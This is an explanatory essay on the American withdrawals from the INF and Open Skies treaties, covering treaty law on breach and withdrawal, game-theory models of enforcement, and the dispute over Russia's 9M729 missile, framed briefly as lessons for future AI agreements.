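# Leaving a Treaty Because the Other Side Broke It: the INF and Open Skies Exits and What They Mean for AI Agreements

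## What does it mean to leave a treaty because the other side broke it?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Treaty on Open Skies were central to arms control between the United States, its European allies and Russia. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and Open Skies let its members photograph one another's territory from the air. The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019 and Open Skies on 22 November 2020. Both times, President Donald Trump's administration said that Russia had broken the treaty, and Russia denied it. Russia then left Open Skies on 18 December 2021, according to the Government of Canada's record of the *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*.

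A government leaves a treaty by sending a notice and waiting some months, but it is much harder to say what other governments should conclude from its exit. A state that leaves because its partner cheated may be showing that cheating has consequences, which gives an honest partner nothing to fear. But a state that has grown tired of its own promises can send the same notice on the same timetable and give the same reason. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) quotes the legal scholar Paul Stephan, who asked how anyone can tell a principled withdrawal from an opportunistic one. Governments that want to limit AI by agreement will face the same difficulty, since sooner or later one of them will accuse another of cheating and have to decide how to respond.

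### The two treaties

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The Arms Control Association's text of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) required each side to destroy all its ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers, and never again possess, produce or flight-test such missiles. The ban covered conventional as well as nuclear missiles, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design mode until its fuel ran out, regardless of how far it had flown in tests. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same missile was legal.

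Verification, meaning the inspections, data exchanges and technical monitoring by which parties check each other's compliance, was unusually thorough for its time. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites and updated it every six months. Inspectors checked the first list, watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed, and made short-notice visits to listed sites (20 a year at first, later 15, then 10). They could also keep a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Each side also monitored the other by satellite, and neither was allowed to hide banned equipment from the other's satellites. Complaints went to a Special Verification Commission, where the two sides met to settle questions of compliance, with no neutral member who could rule on them. NTI's *INF Treaty*, a summary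 by an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, records that the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, after only 13 years. So when the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, over the cruise missile later known as the 9M729, neither country could use the treaty to send inspectors.

The Open Skies treaty let its parties photograph one another's territory from the air, but it did not limit weapons. Under the official text, the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), a party could give another party 72 hours' notice and then fly an unarmed aircraft over "any point on the entire territory". The host could ask for route changes on grounds such as weather or flight safety, but it could not put a military base off limits. Host officials were on board, the cameras could resolve nothing finer than 30 centimetres, and every other party could ask for copies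 of the pictures. Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, counts 34 parties before the American exit and more than 1,500 flights since the treaty took effect in 2002. The United States had an annual quota of 42 flights, as did Russia jointly with Belarus, and no other party had more than 12. Satellites already gave the United States most of what the flights could show. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) points out that most of the other members had no observation satellites, so the flights mattered more to them.

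Cheating on the INF Treaty therefore meant having a forbidden missile, which a violator would try to hide. Under Open Skies, it meant refusing a flight or cutting it short, which the observing country knew about at once. The American complaints about Open Skies were about flight restrictions like these, and the argument was over whether the treaty allowed them.

### Suspending or ending a treaty for material breach

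The general rule is in Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets out how treaties begin, operate and end. A wronged party may respond to a material breach, which is either an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a rule essential to the treaty's purpose. Possessing a banned missile easily fits that definition, because the INF Treaty existed to abolish such missiles. It is harder to say whether capping the length of flights over one region does.

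The wronged party's options depend on how many parties the treaty has. If there are two, the wronged party may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. Suspension halts performance for a time, but the treaty continues to exist.

With many parties the rule is stricter:

- All the other parties, if they are unanimous, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either with the violator alone or for everyone.
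- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself if a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party".

*Some Remarks on the US Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (Xiouri 2020) gives disarmament treaties as the characteristic example of that last situation. If one member rearms, restraint becomes more dangerous for all the others. But no single member of a multilateral treaty can use a breach to terminate it.

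This matters for the INF Treaty because it is not obvious how many parties it had. It began with two, but after the Soviet Union broke up, several successor states took on its obligations. Xiouri counts five parties: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Anderson (2018), in *Three Ways to Leave the INF Treaty*, found the law on this point unsettled and the American position unclear. If Xiouri is right, the United States could not lawfully terminate the treaty for breach on its own, but it could suspend the treaty or withdraw under the treaty's own exit clause.

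The United States never joined the Vienna Convention, but it accepts Article 60 as a fair statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. The convention also requires the accuser to notify the other parties, give its reasons, normally wait three months, and seek a peaceful settlement if anyone objects. Anderson writes that these steps generally do not count as custom and so do not bind the United States. An accused state is therefore not guaranteed a hearing. Under the convention, a state that learns of a breach and then acquiesces in the treaty's continuation can also lose the right to invoke the breach, so a government that wants to keep that right has to object.

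American officials said in 2019 that the United States had suspended "its obligations" under the INF Treaty, as if Russia's obligations continued. Xiouri objects that suspension releases both sides from performing towards each other, so the violator is also free of its obligations while the suspension lasts. But suspension is easy to undo. Anderson points out that the United States could have suspended only the ban on developing missiles and kept the provisions on notifications, monitoring and the commission. If Russia had then complied, the treaty could have come back into full force without new negotiations, whereas a new treaty would almost certainly have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

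### Countermeasures

The law of state responsibility, which covers wrongful acts by states in general, provides a milder response called a countermeasure. This is a reversible and proportionate refusal to perform an obligation, meant to bring a violator back into compliance. For example, if one member of Open Skies cuts another's flight short, the wronged member might shorten the violator's next flight by about as much, and restore the full distance once the violator does.

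The legal threshold is lower than for suspension, since the violation need not be a material breach. The obligation also stays in force throughout; the wronged state has an excuse for not performing it, and the excuse runs out when the violator complies. Until December 2018 the United States had accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty without using the words "material breach", and Xiouri notes that until then it remained an open question which body of law Washington would rely on. (Whether such limited penalties work in practice is a separate matter, and a later section takes it up.)

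### The withdrawal clause

Most modern treaties also contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after giving notice, even if no one has broken the treaty. Withdrawal is more common than one might think. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. A government will promise more if it knows it can leave should the bargain turn bad. But it can also leave when compliance has merely become inconvenient, and partners who expect this will put less into the treaty from the start.

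Most withdrawal clauses require no justification, but those in arms control treaties often do. Article XV of the INF Treaty let a party leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The party had to give six months' notice and state what the events were, but the words "if it decides" left the judgment to that party. Abram Chayes, who studied clauses of this kind in 1972, concluded that every part of the test was "referred exclusively to the unilateral decision of the withdrawing party". The INF Treaty provided no way to contest that decision.

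Open Skies required even less. A party had to give at least six months' notice but did not have to give a reason. The two depositaries, Canada and Hungary, which kept the treaty's official records, then had to call a conference of all the members, to be held 30 to 60 days after the notice. Its only purpose was to consider how the withdrawal would affect the treaty.

The notice period can also serve as a cure period, the time a violator gets to return to compliance before a penalty takes effect. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its withdrawal notice at any time before the notice takes effect, and the United States said in both cases that Russian compliance could change the outcome.

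### Why the route leaves the motive open

On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty and gave six months' notice that it would withdraw. According to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2019), the State Department based the suspension on customary law, citing Russia's material breach, and the withdrawal on Article XV of the treaty. The White House (2019) explained the decision by saying that "violations must have consequences."

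The United States had the right to suspend the treaty only if Russia had committed a material breach, but it could withdraw without claiming one. The withdrawal notice named Russian noncompliance as the extraordinary event, but it could have named something else. Before the notice went out, Anderson thought that China's growing arsenal of intermediate-range missiles, which the treaty did not cover, would also have been a plausible ground. When Trump first announced the exit in October 2018, he cited the Russian violation and also complained that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage against China, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). Observers thus had two possible reasons to consider, and Article XV did not require the United States to show which one had motivated the withdrawal.

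The choice between suspending a treaty and withdrawing from it is some evidence of a government's motive, but weaker evidence than it seems. Anderson expected suspension to suggest that the United States really wanted Russia back in compliance, and withdrawal to suggest that it had lost interest in the treaty. Xiouri guesses that the United States used Article XV because the law gave it no other way to end a multilateral treaty on its own. A government that wanted to punish Russia would have faced the same obstacle. Still, the United States could have suspended the treaty without withdrawing, which would have allowed it to build the missiles and left a treaty for Russia to return to.

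The legal form mattered even less for Open Skies. The treaty's withdrawal clause required no reason, so the United States did not have to accuse Russia of a breach in order to leave. It made that accusation in public statements.

### Three readings of an exit

When a state leaves a treaty in this way, observers can see the exit as enforcement, opportunism or a sign of unreliability. These interpretations differ mostly in what they predict about the state's next agreement.

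Exit as enforcement means leaving in order to penalise a violation by another party, with the aim of restoring compliance or deterring later violations. If this is right, the state will keep its next agreement for as long as its partner does, even when the limits begin to hurt. The partner's best protection is to comply and to be able to prove it. (Proof matters because an enforcer can make mistakes. It may walk out on an honest partner after a false alarm, a sign of violation that appears although the other side has complied.)

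Exit as opportunism means leaving because the treaty's limits have become inconvenient, while citing the other side's violation as the reason. Such a state will keep its next agreement while the limits constrain it little, then search its partner's record for violations once they constrain it more. Compliance still gives the partner some protection, because a clean record leaves the opportunist without a good excuse, but in a complicated treaty there is nearly always some dispute to cite.

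A state is unreliable if it tends to abandon its commitments even when the other side keeps its own. A partner gains almost nothing by complying with a treaty with such a state, so a sensible government would take its benefits early, avoid concessions it could not reverse, or decline to sign.

| Partner's conduct | Treaty's limits | If the state is an enforcer | If it is an opportunist | If it is unreliable |
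|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Cheap to keep | Stays | Stays | May leave anyway |
| Complies | Inconvenient | Stays | Looks for a violation to cite | Probably leaves |
| Cheats | Cheap to keep | Threatens to leave, and leaves if the cheating goes on | Stays and plays the cheating down | May leave, whatever the cheating |
| Cheats | Inconvenient | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

If the American account of Russia's missile is right, and if Trump meant what he said about China, then the INF exit belongs in the bottom row, where all three kinds of state do the same thing. We therefore can't tell which kind of state the United States is from its exit alone. The evidence has to come from what Washington did in the years before it gave notice, what remedy it would have accepted, and how it has treated partners who kept their word.

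## How could leaving a treaty enforce it?

Around 1960, the debate over arms control was mostly about detection, especially whether inspectors and instruments could catch a secret nuclear test. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this left out the harder half of the problem. In his 1960 RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, he argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears consequences that outweigh what it gains by cheating. His essay "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, became the classic statement of the argument.

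The argument that leaving a treaty can enforce it starts from the idea that inspections alone may not deter cheating. They can improve the odds of catching a cheater, but a government will still cheat if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews the reactions Iklé considered, nearly all of which he doubted would work. He thought people around the world would soon forget a violation. He also thought economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and were unlikely to achieve much without military measures behind them.

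Iklé divided the military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures return the military situation to what it was before the treaty. He thought them a weak deterrent, because a cheater would expect to end up, at worst, where it had started. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than it was before the treaty. They should deter better, but they require what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured state, which has to pay for more weapons and risk a fiercer arms race.

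Likely detection is not always enough to prevent a violation, as a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 the United States found one under construction 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing the wrong way. Nobody could have expected to keep it secret for long. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviet leaders because they assumed that they could live with the American response. The same study covers German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, Iraq's violations of its disarmament obligations after 1991, and North Korea's violations of its nuclear promises. In none of the four cases did the prospect of a response prevent the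 violation. Koch and colleagues anticipate the objection that the sample is skewed, since somebody cheated in every case, and answer that arms control agreements nobody ever violated are rare. Still, four violations can't show how often threats of punishment work.

### Why a democracy may let a violation pass

Iklé was pessimistic largely because he expected the injured government to protect "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion." Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who had opposed the SALT II arms treaty, restated Iklé's reasons in a 1983 article that Ronald Reagan's national security adviser recommended to the president. The article is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

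Violators seldom confess, so a leader who accuses another country of breaking a treaty has to persuade voters with evidence that may not convince them. If that leader championed the treaty, the accusation is also an admission of failure. The leader then has to propose a remedy, which will probably cost more and frighten people more than carrying on as before. Wallop repeats Iklé's example of Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from acknowledging German violations of the Treaty of Versailles. There is also usually another round of talks that an accusation might wreck. Meanwhile the violator grows stronger, which makes accommodating it look more attractive each year.

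Alliances make enforcement even harder, because one ally's hesitation can give the others a reason to hesitate. Britain and France were the main enforcers of Versailles in the 1920s, and Germany complied more when they acted together. But Britain had some sympathy for loosening the terms, while France wanted them applied strictly, and Koch and colleagues describe how the German government exploited this disagreement. When Hitler openly repudiated the military limits in 1935, the Allies only protested.

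In treaties with many members, some have little at stake in a given violation. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that East Asian governments showed as little interest in Iraq's compliance. A government may also have a good reason to keep quiet about a violation. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a system of rules, because it shows everyone how common cheating is and makes it look more threatening. They argue that enforcers who understand this choose which violations to reveal.

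Wallop disliked arms control, but he wrote as if every leader wanted to save the treaty. A leader who would be glad to see the treaty end has no reputation staked on it, doesn't mind wrecking the talks, and may want the new weapons anyway. If Iklé was right about what keeps governments from punishing violations, the governments most willing to punish them will often be those that already disliked the treaty.

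### The treaty as a repeated game

We can use game theory to work out how large a penalty must be to deter cheating. Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed not to build a certain weapon, and every year each state either complies or arms. The numbers below are their payoffs for the year, with A's first.

| | B complies | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

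This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B complies, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by complying. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by complying. Arming is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B. So if they play only once, both arm and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both complied.

If the states face the same choice every year, the treaty can hold, because a state that cheats this year may lose the other's cooperation next year. How much that loss matters depends on *d*, the weight the state puts on the future, which is a number between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 of a point now. Suppose each state promises to comply until it catches the other cheating, and then to arm forever. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this the "grim strategy", and it is the closest thing in the theory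 to leaving a treaty permanently. The threat is believable in one respect, because once each side expects the other to arm, neither gains by complying alone.

A state's yearly payoff is *T* (5) if it cheats while the other side complies, *R* (3) if both comply, and *P* (1) if both arm. The other side detects cheating with probability *q* each year. A state that complies forever gets *R* every year, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total.

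A state that decides to cheat until the other side catches it gets *T* this year. With probability *q* the treaty then ends, and it gets *P* in every later year. With probability 1 − *q* it gets away with it and faces the same situation next year. If *V* is the total value of cheating, then

V = T + d[qP/(1 − d) + (1 − q)V]

and solving for *V* gives

V = [T + dqP/(1 − d)] / (1 − d + dq).

Compliance holds if R/(1 − d) is at least as large as *V*. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d)(1 − d + dq) and collecting terms leaves

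dq(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R).

The right-hand side contains the extra payoff from a year of cheating, and the left-hand side what the cheater puts at risk. Solving for *d*:

**d ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)]**

With the payoffs above, *T* − *R* and *R* − *P* are both 2. If detection is certain (*q* = 1), the treaty holds when *d* is at least 2/4, or 0.5. If the chance of detection is one in four (*q* = 0.25), *d* has to be at least 2/2.5, or 0.8. The penalty is the same in both cases, but with poor monitoring the cheater collects its 5 for four years on average before the penalty begins. So a threat that would deter a fairly short-sighted government from a visible violation, such as refusing an observation flight, may not deter it from hiding a missile.

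Verification can also help by making cheating less valuable. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) counts this effect of inspections as well as their effect on the chance of detection. A state that has to hide its missiles may have to build fewer of them or go without proper testing. If that cuts the payoff from cheating from 5 to 4, the required *d* at *q* = 0.25 falls from 0.8 to 0.67, the same drop that doubling the chance of detection would achieve.

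If both states understand all this and the condition holds, neither cheats and neither leaves. An actual exit therefore means that some part of this account did not hold. The violator may not have believed the threat or may have cared too little about the future, or the leaver may have been mistaken about the violation or had its own reasons to go. The threat has already failed to deter that violator, but leaving might still bring it back into compliance or deter the next one.

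### What the leaver has to do next

In this model, the violator's payoff drops to 1 because the other side arms, not because it gives notice of withdrawal. If the leaver gives notice and then builds nothing, the violator keeps getting 5 while the leaver gets 0. Such an exit rewards cheating, because the violator is now free of the treaty and can openly deploy what it used to hide.

The formula covers this if *P* stands for whatever the violator actually gets after the exit:

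| What the leaver does after leaving | Violator's yearly payoff | *d* needed if *q* = 1 | *d* needed if *q* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes beyond restoring the balance | 0 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Arms as if there had been no treaty | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Arms half-heartedly | 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Does not arm | 5 | no value is enough | no value is enough |

If the violator's payoff after the other side leaves is at least 3, the same as it would get by complying, nothing deters it from violating the treaty, however good the monitoring is.

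The first two rows are Iklé's punitive and restorative measures. Punitive measures need a penalty from outside the basic game, because a state in that game can always get at least 1 by arming. Restorative measures look more effective in the model than in Iklé's account. He compared the cheater's outcome with having no treaty, so the cheater breaks even. In the model, the cheater could have kept getting 3 by complying, so returning to 1 is a loss. Which comparison is right depends on how much the violator valued the treaty. If mutual compliance was worth only 1.5 to it, the required *d* rises to about 0.88 even when detection is certain, and Iklé's account is close to right. Koch and colleagues found that in three of their four cases the violator generally cared far more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it.

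Delay weakens the penalty as well. A government can give notice quickly, but it may need years to develop missiles and find somewhere to put them. Suppose it detects the cheating at once, but its own missiles start to hurt the violator four years later than in the basic model. The cheater then gets 5 a year for five years before dropping to 1, and the required *d* rises from 0.5 to about 0.87. A state that had the missiles ready before it left would have a much more effective threat, though it might also look as if it had been planning to leave.

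Some exits hurt on their own. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s and later rejoined both. Helfer describes how it used the exits, and the loss of funding and support that came with them, to press both bodies to change. These organisations needed American money. By contrast, a state that leaves an arms control treaty mostly withdraws its own restraint and the access it gave to inspectors or aircraft, so the exit hurts a violator only as much as the violator minds losing those. A later section considers whether Russia minded in 2019 and 2020.

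### False alarms, second chances and penalties that pay

The argument so far assumes that the other side's detectors never make a mistake. In practice, a false alarm can set off the penalty when nobody has cheated. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled this problem in a cartel in their 1984 paper, *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Firms in a cartel agree to restrict production to keep the price high, but each sees the market price and not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that somebody is cheating or just that demand is weak. The firms in the model punish a low price without knowing which it is. When the price falls below a set level, they all produce more for a fixed period and then go back to cooperating.

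This arrangement stops firms from cheating, so every price war results from weak demand, and the firms know it. They still have to carry out the price wars, because a firm that could always blame the market would have an incentive to cheat. Similarly, if states can't directly observe whether their treaty partners comply, a threat strong enough to deter cheating will sometimes be carried out against an honest partner, but forgiving every doubtful case would remove the deterrent.

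False alarms also make compliance less attractive, because a state that complies may lose the treaty anyway. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% a year and the chance of detection stays at one in four, the required *d* in the treaty game rises from 0.8 to about 0.87. Some penalties are bound to be mistaken, so temporary penalties are better than permanent ones, which is why Green and Porter's firms do not punish forever.

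Permanent penalties are also hard to sustain because both sides would eventually rather end them. Two states that have gone back to arming each get 1 point a year and could get 3 by signing a new treaty. The injured state gains nothing by refusing, and the violator knows that. A violator that expects a quick reconciliation has little to fear. Suppose detection is certain and the two sides restore the treaty after one year of arming. Cheating then gains the violator 2 points this year and loses it 2 points next year. Since next year's points count for less, the violator comes out ahead. If the arming lasts two years instead, complying is the better choice for any *d* above about 0.62. So the injured state has to be able to refuse a new treaty for a while, even though both states would benefit from one.

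In theory, the treaty can avoid this problem by requiring the violator to comply for a time while the injured state arms, before the treaty resumes. During that time the injured state gets 5 and the violator gets 0, so the injured state has little reason to forgive early. This makes the threat credible, because the injured state now does better by punishing than by cooperating. But it is also troubling, because it gives that state a motive to find violations, exaggerate doubtful ones and turn down offers to settle.

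The same thing happens if a state comes to prefer having no treaty, say because a third country is building the forbidden weapons. Leaving then involves no sacrifice, let alone Iklé's double sacrifice. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that states have often used arms control to gain an advantage, by setting stricter limits for a rival or by banning the weapons that suit the rival best, and that an agreement's purpose can change over time. A treaty that favored one side when it signed may burden that side thirty years later.

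This makes it hard to tell a believable enforcer from an opportunist. Partners should take a threat to leave more seriously when the state making it would not mind leaving, but they also have the most reason to doubt that state's accusations. An exit that plainly harms the leaver is better evidence that it meant to enforce the treaty, but governments find such exits hard to carry out, for the reasons Iklé gave. A later section discusses how observers might work out the leaver's motive in a given case.

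### Do treaties need enforcing at all?

The argument so far assumes that states violate treaties because they expect to gain from it. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that this is usually wrong, first in a 1993 article, "On Compliance", and more fully in their 1995 book *The New Sovereignty*. In their view, which Downs and colleagues call the "managerial" school, states mostly keep their treaties with very little enforcement. When a state fails to comply, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or social or economic changes are beyond its control. They therefore recommend discussing the problem, improving the procedures for settling disputes, providing money or technical help, and making everyone's conduct more visible. They think visibility itself deters violations, because a state that is likely to be found out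 expects to gain less from cheating.

The managerial school objects to retaliation for three reasons. It may set off a long series of counter-retaliations that does more harm than the violation did. Only powerful states can impose sanctions alone, so the practice looks illegitimate to the others. And Ronald Mitchell, who studied oil pollution from ships, noted that a state that stops complying to punish one violator also hurts the members that complied, and may not hurt the violator enough to change its behaviour. This last objection applies to leaving any treaty with many members, including Open Skies, but hardly to one that works between two sides.

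Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good, but think the managerial school has misread the reason. They compare it to a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes with fewer rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras have switched to easier music. States may likewise be choosing treaties that ask little of them. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because states gain little by breaking it.

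In their model, with *d* at 0.95, two states start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even a threat to end it forever can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

In their account, the size of the penalty depends only on what the violator gains, and need not match the violation or the harm done to the other party. This is hard to reconcile with the law of countermeasures, which requires a proportionate response. When one side refuses a flight and the other refuses one in return, the same penalty may meet both standards, because everyone sees the refusal at once. But if the violation is a hidden weapon with a one-in-four chance of detection each year, the penalty has to be about four times a single year's gain,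 and more if the violator discounts the future.

Downs and colleagues found that many American arms agreements since 1945 were as shallow as their theory predicts. SALT II, for example, let both sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, which is hard to explain by ambiguous wording or a lack of capacity to comply.

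Both schools cite the success of the rules against oil tankers dumping oil at sea as support for their view. Limits on discharges had little effect between 1954 and 1978. The International Maritime Organization then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits transparency, since an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The rule probably needed both transparency and the threat of detention. In the treaty game, the new rule raised *q* and the detentions lowered *P*.

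None of this shows how many violations are deliberate. Downs and colleagues say they chose their cases as counterexamples, not as typical ones, and acknowledge that new ideas, technology and prices have increased cooperation more than either school's methods. They are also unsure how to interpret the INF Treaty. It was deep, since it abolished a whole class of missiles, and it had no provision for enforcement, so it appeared to support the managerial school. But the Soviet government that signed it soon disappeared, and they doubt that its old plans were a fair measure of what the treaty had required Moscow to give up. By the time the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty, a different government in Moscow was deciding whether the limits were worth keeping.

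## What was the American case for leaving the INF Treaty?

Russian officials disliked the INF Treaty long before the United States accused them of breaking it. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, a former defence minister, told the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave so that it could deploy missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China, none of which belonged to the treaty. That year Russia also proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles. The United States supported the idea, but no other country joined. The Congressional Research Service recounts both episodes in *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) and points out that Russia could have withdrawn. The United States argued that Russia instead stayed in to keep the United States restrained, and built the missile in secret.

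### One missile, two launchers

In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (30 November 2018), Coats set out the technical charge. He said that Russia's Novator design bureau probably began developing the 9M729 missile by the mid-2000s, and that Russia started test flights late in that decade and finished them by 2015. According to Coats, Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances "well over 500 kilometers", then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers.

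Each kind of test could look lawful by itself. The treaty did not limit missiles for ships and aircraft, and engineers need somewhere on land to test them. Article VII therefore allowed cruise missiles not meant for use from the ground to be fired from a fixed launcher at a test site, as long as the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles. An observer who saw a missile fly 2,000 km from such a launcher, for example, could reasonably take it for a naval weapon, while a missile that flew 400 km from a truck could be taken for a short-range missile, which the treaty allowed.

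If the two missiles are the same, neither explanation works. The truck shows that Russia meant to use the missile from the ground, so the exemption did not cover the long flights. The long flights show that the missile can go further than 500 km, so the treaty's definition of range made it illegal even on short flights. The treaty therefore banned every missile of that type, and every launcher of a type that had ever contained or fired one.

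The charge therefore depended on showing that Russia had fired the same type of missile from both launchers, which was difficult. The missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis, writing on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2015), thought the 9M729 and a naval missile, the 3M14, probably looked identical from the outside. Coats believed Russia had counted on such confusion, since it was also testing lawful cruise missiles at the same site. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official under Barack Obama, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had seen the tests begin in 2008 but learned only "later in the test series" that the missile was ground-launched. The administration briefed Congress in late 2011. Some senators suspected it had kept quiet while the Senate debated New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, to protect that treaty. The Congressional Research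 Service thinks the administration may just have needed time to gather evidence.

Some analysts outside the government suspected a smaller offence, that Russia had tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher to save money. In 2014 a Russian newspaper had quoted a Defence Ministry source about a naval missile that flew 2,600 km from a "ground-based platform". But the American finding rested on several tests, and Russia apparently never offered this fairly harmless explanation in the talks. Lewis also rejected the idea that a land version of a naval missile was a technicality. The treaty had required the United States to destroy the Gryphon, a ground-launched version of its naval Tomahawk.

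The American government never published its flight data, and its public statements were sometimes hard to reconcile. In 2015 an official described a missile "flight-tested as a ground-launched cruise-missile system" to banned ranges. Coats later said that the flights from the mobile launcher all stayed under the limit and only those from the fixed launcher exceeded it. The official may have been summarising loosely, but outsiders did not learn exactly what the charge was until 2018.

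### Five years of complaints

American officials first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013. Russia replied that it had investigated the matter and considered the case closed. In July 2014 the State Department publicly found Russia in violation, and Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin to propose talks. When the two sides met that September, the Russian delegation denied the charge, complained that the Americans had brought no details, and accused the United States of violations of its own.

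The United States later said that it had given Russia the internal name of the mobile launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. It also called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for compliance disputes, which had not met since 2000. The commission met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016 and made no progress. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also sent delegations, which fits Xiouri's view that the treaty had five parties. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the United States raised the missile with Russia more than 30 times before deciding to withdraw.

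Coats said that Russia consistently denied everything, demanded more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation, and made false counter-accusations. This does not prove guilt, because an innocent government would also deny the charge and ask for the evidence. Russia acknowledged the new missile only after the United States had made its name public, which is more suspicious. Coats also said that Russia never answered questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

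### Why the Obama administration stayed

Obama's officials said that the treaty still served the security of the United States and its allies, and that they wanted Russia back in compliance. They also thought exposure was restraining Russia. Gottemoeller told Congress in December 2015 that Russia had not yet begun deploying the missile and was not free to do so, because deployment would confirm to the world that it had been cheating.

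This argument did not hold for long. In October 2016 the press reported that Russia was producing more missiles than a test programme needed, and Russia apparently deployed the first ones that December. Exposure may have delayed the deployment, but by Coats's dates Russia did not finish testing until 2015, so it may have fielded the missile about as soon as it was ready.

There were better reasons to stay. Leaving would free Russia to build as many of the missiles as it liked, and the violation had so far done the United States little harm. James Mattis, Donald Trump's first defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", although it could erode other arms control agreements if the United States let it stand. The treaty also allowed the United States to threaten the same targets from ships and aircraft.

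Staying in a treaty despite a violation had also worked once before. The United States declared the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in January 1984 but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet Union stopped construction in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and began to take the radar down in 1990. But that was seven years after the radar's discovery, and the unfinished radar posed no threat in the meantime, whereas Russia was already fielding the 9M729.

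Obama's critics in Congress thought he was letting Russia violate the treaty without consequences. In October 2016 the Republican representatives Mac Thornberry and Devin Nunes called for sanctions and military measures to make Russia understand "the cost of its illegal activity." The Pentagon had been studying military responses since 2014, including new intermediate-range missiles, but the administration left office without announcing any.

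### From pressure to withdrawal

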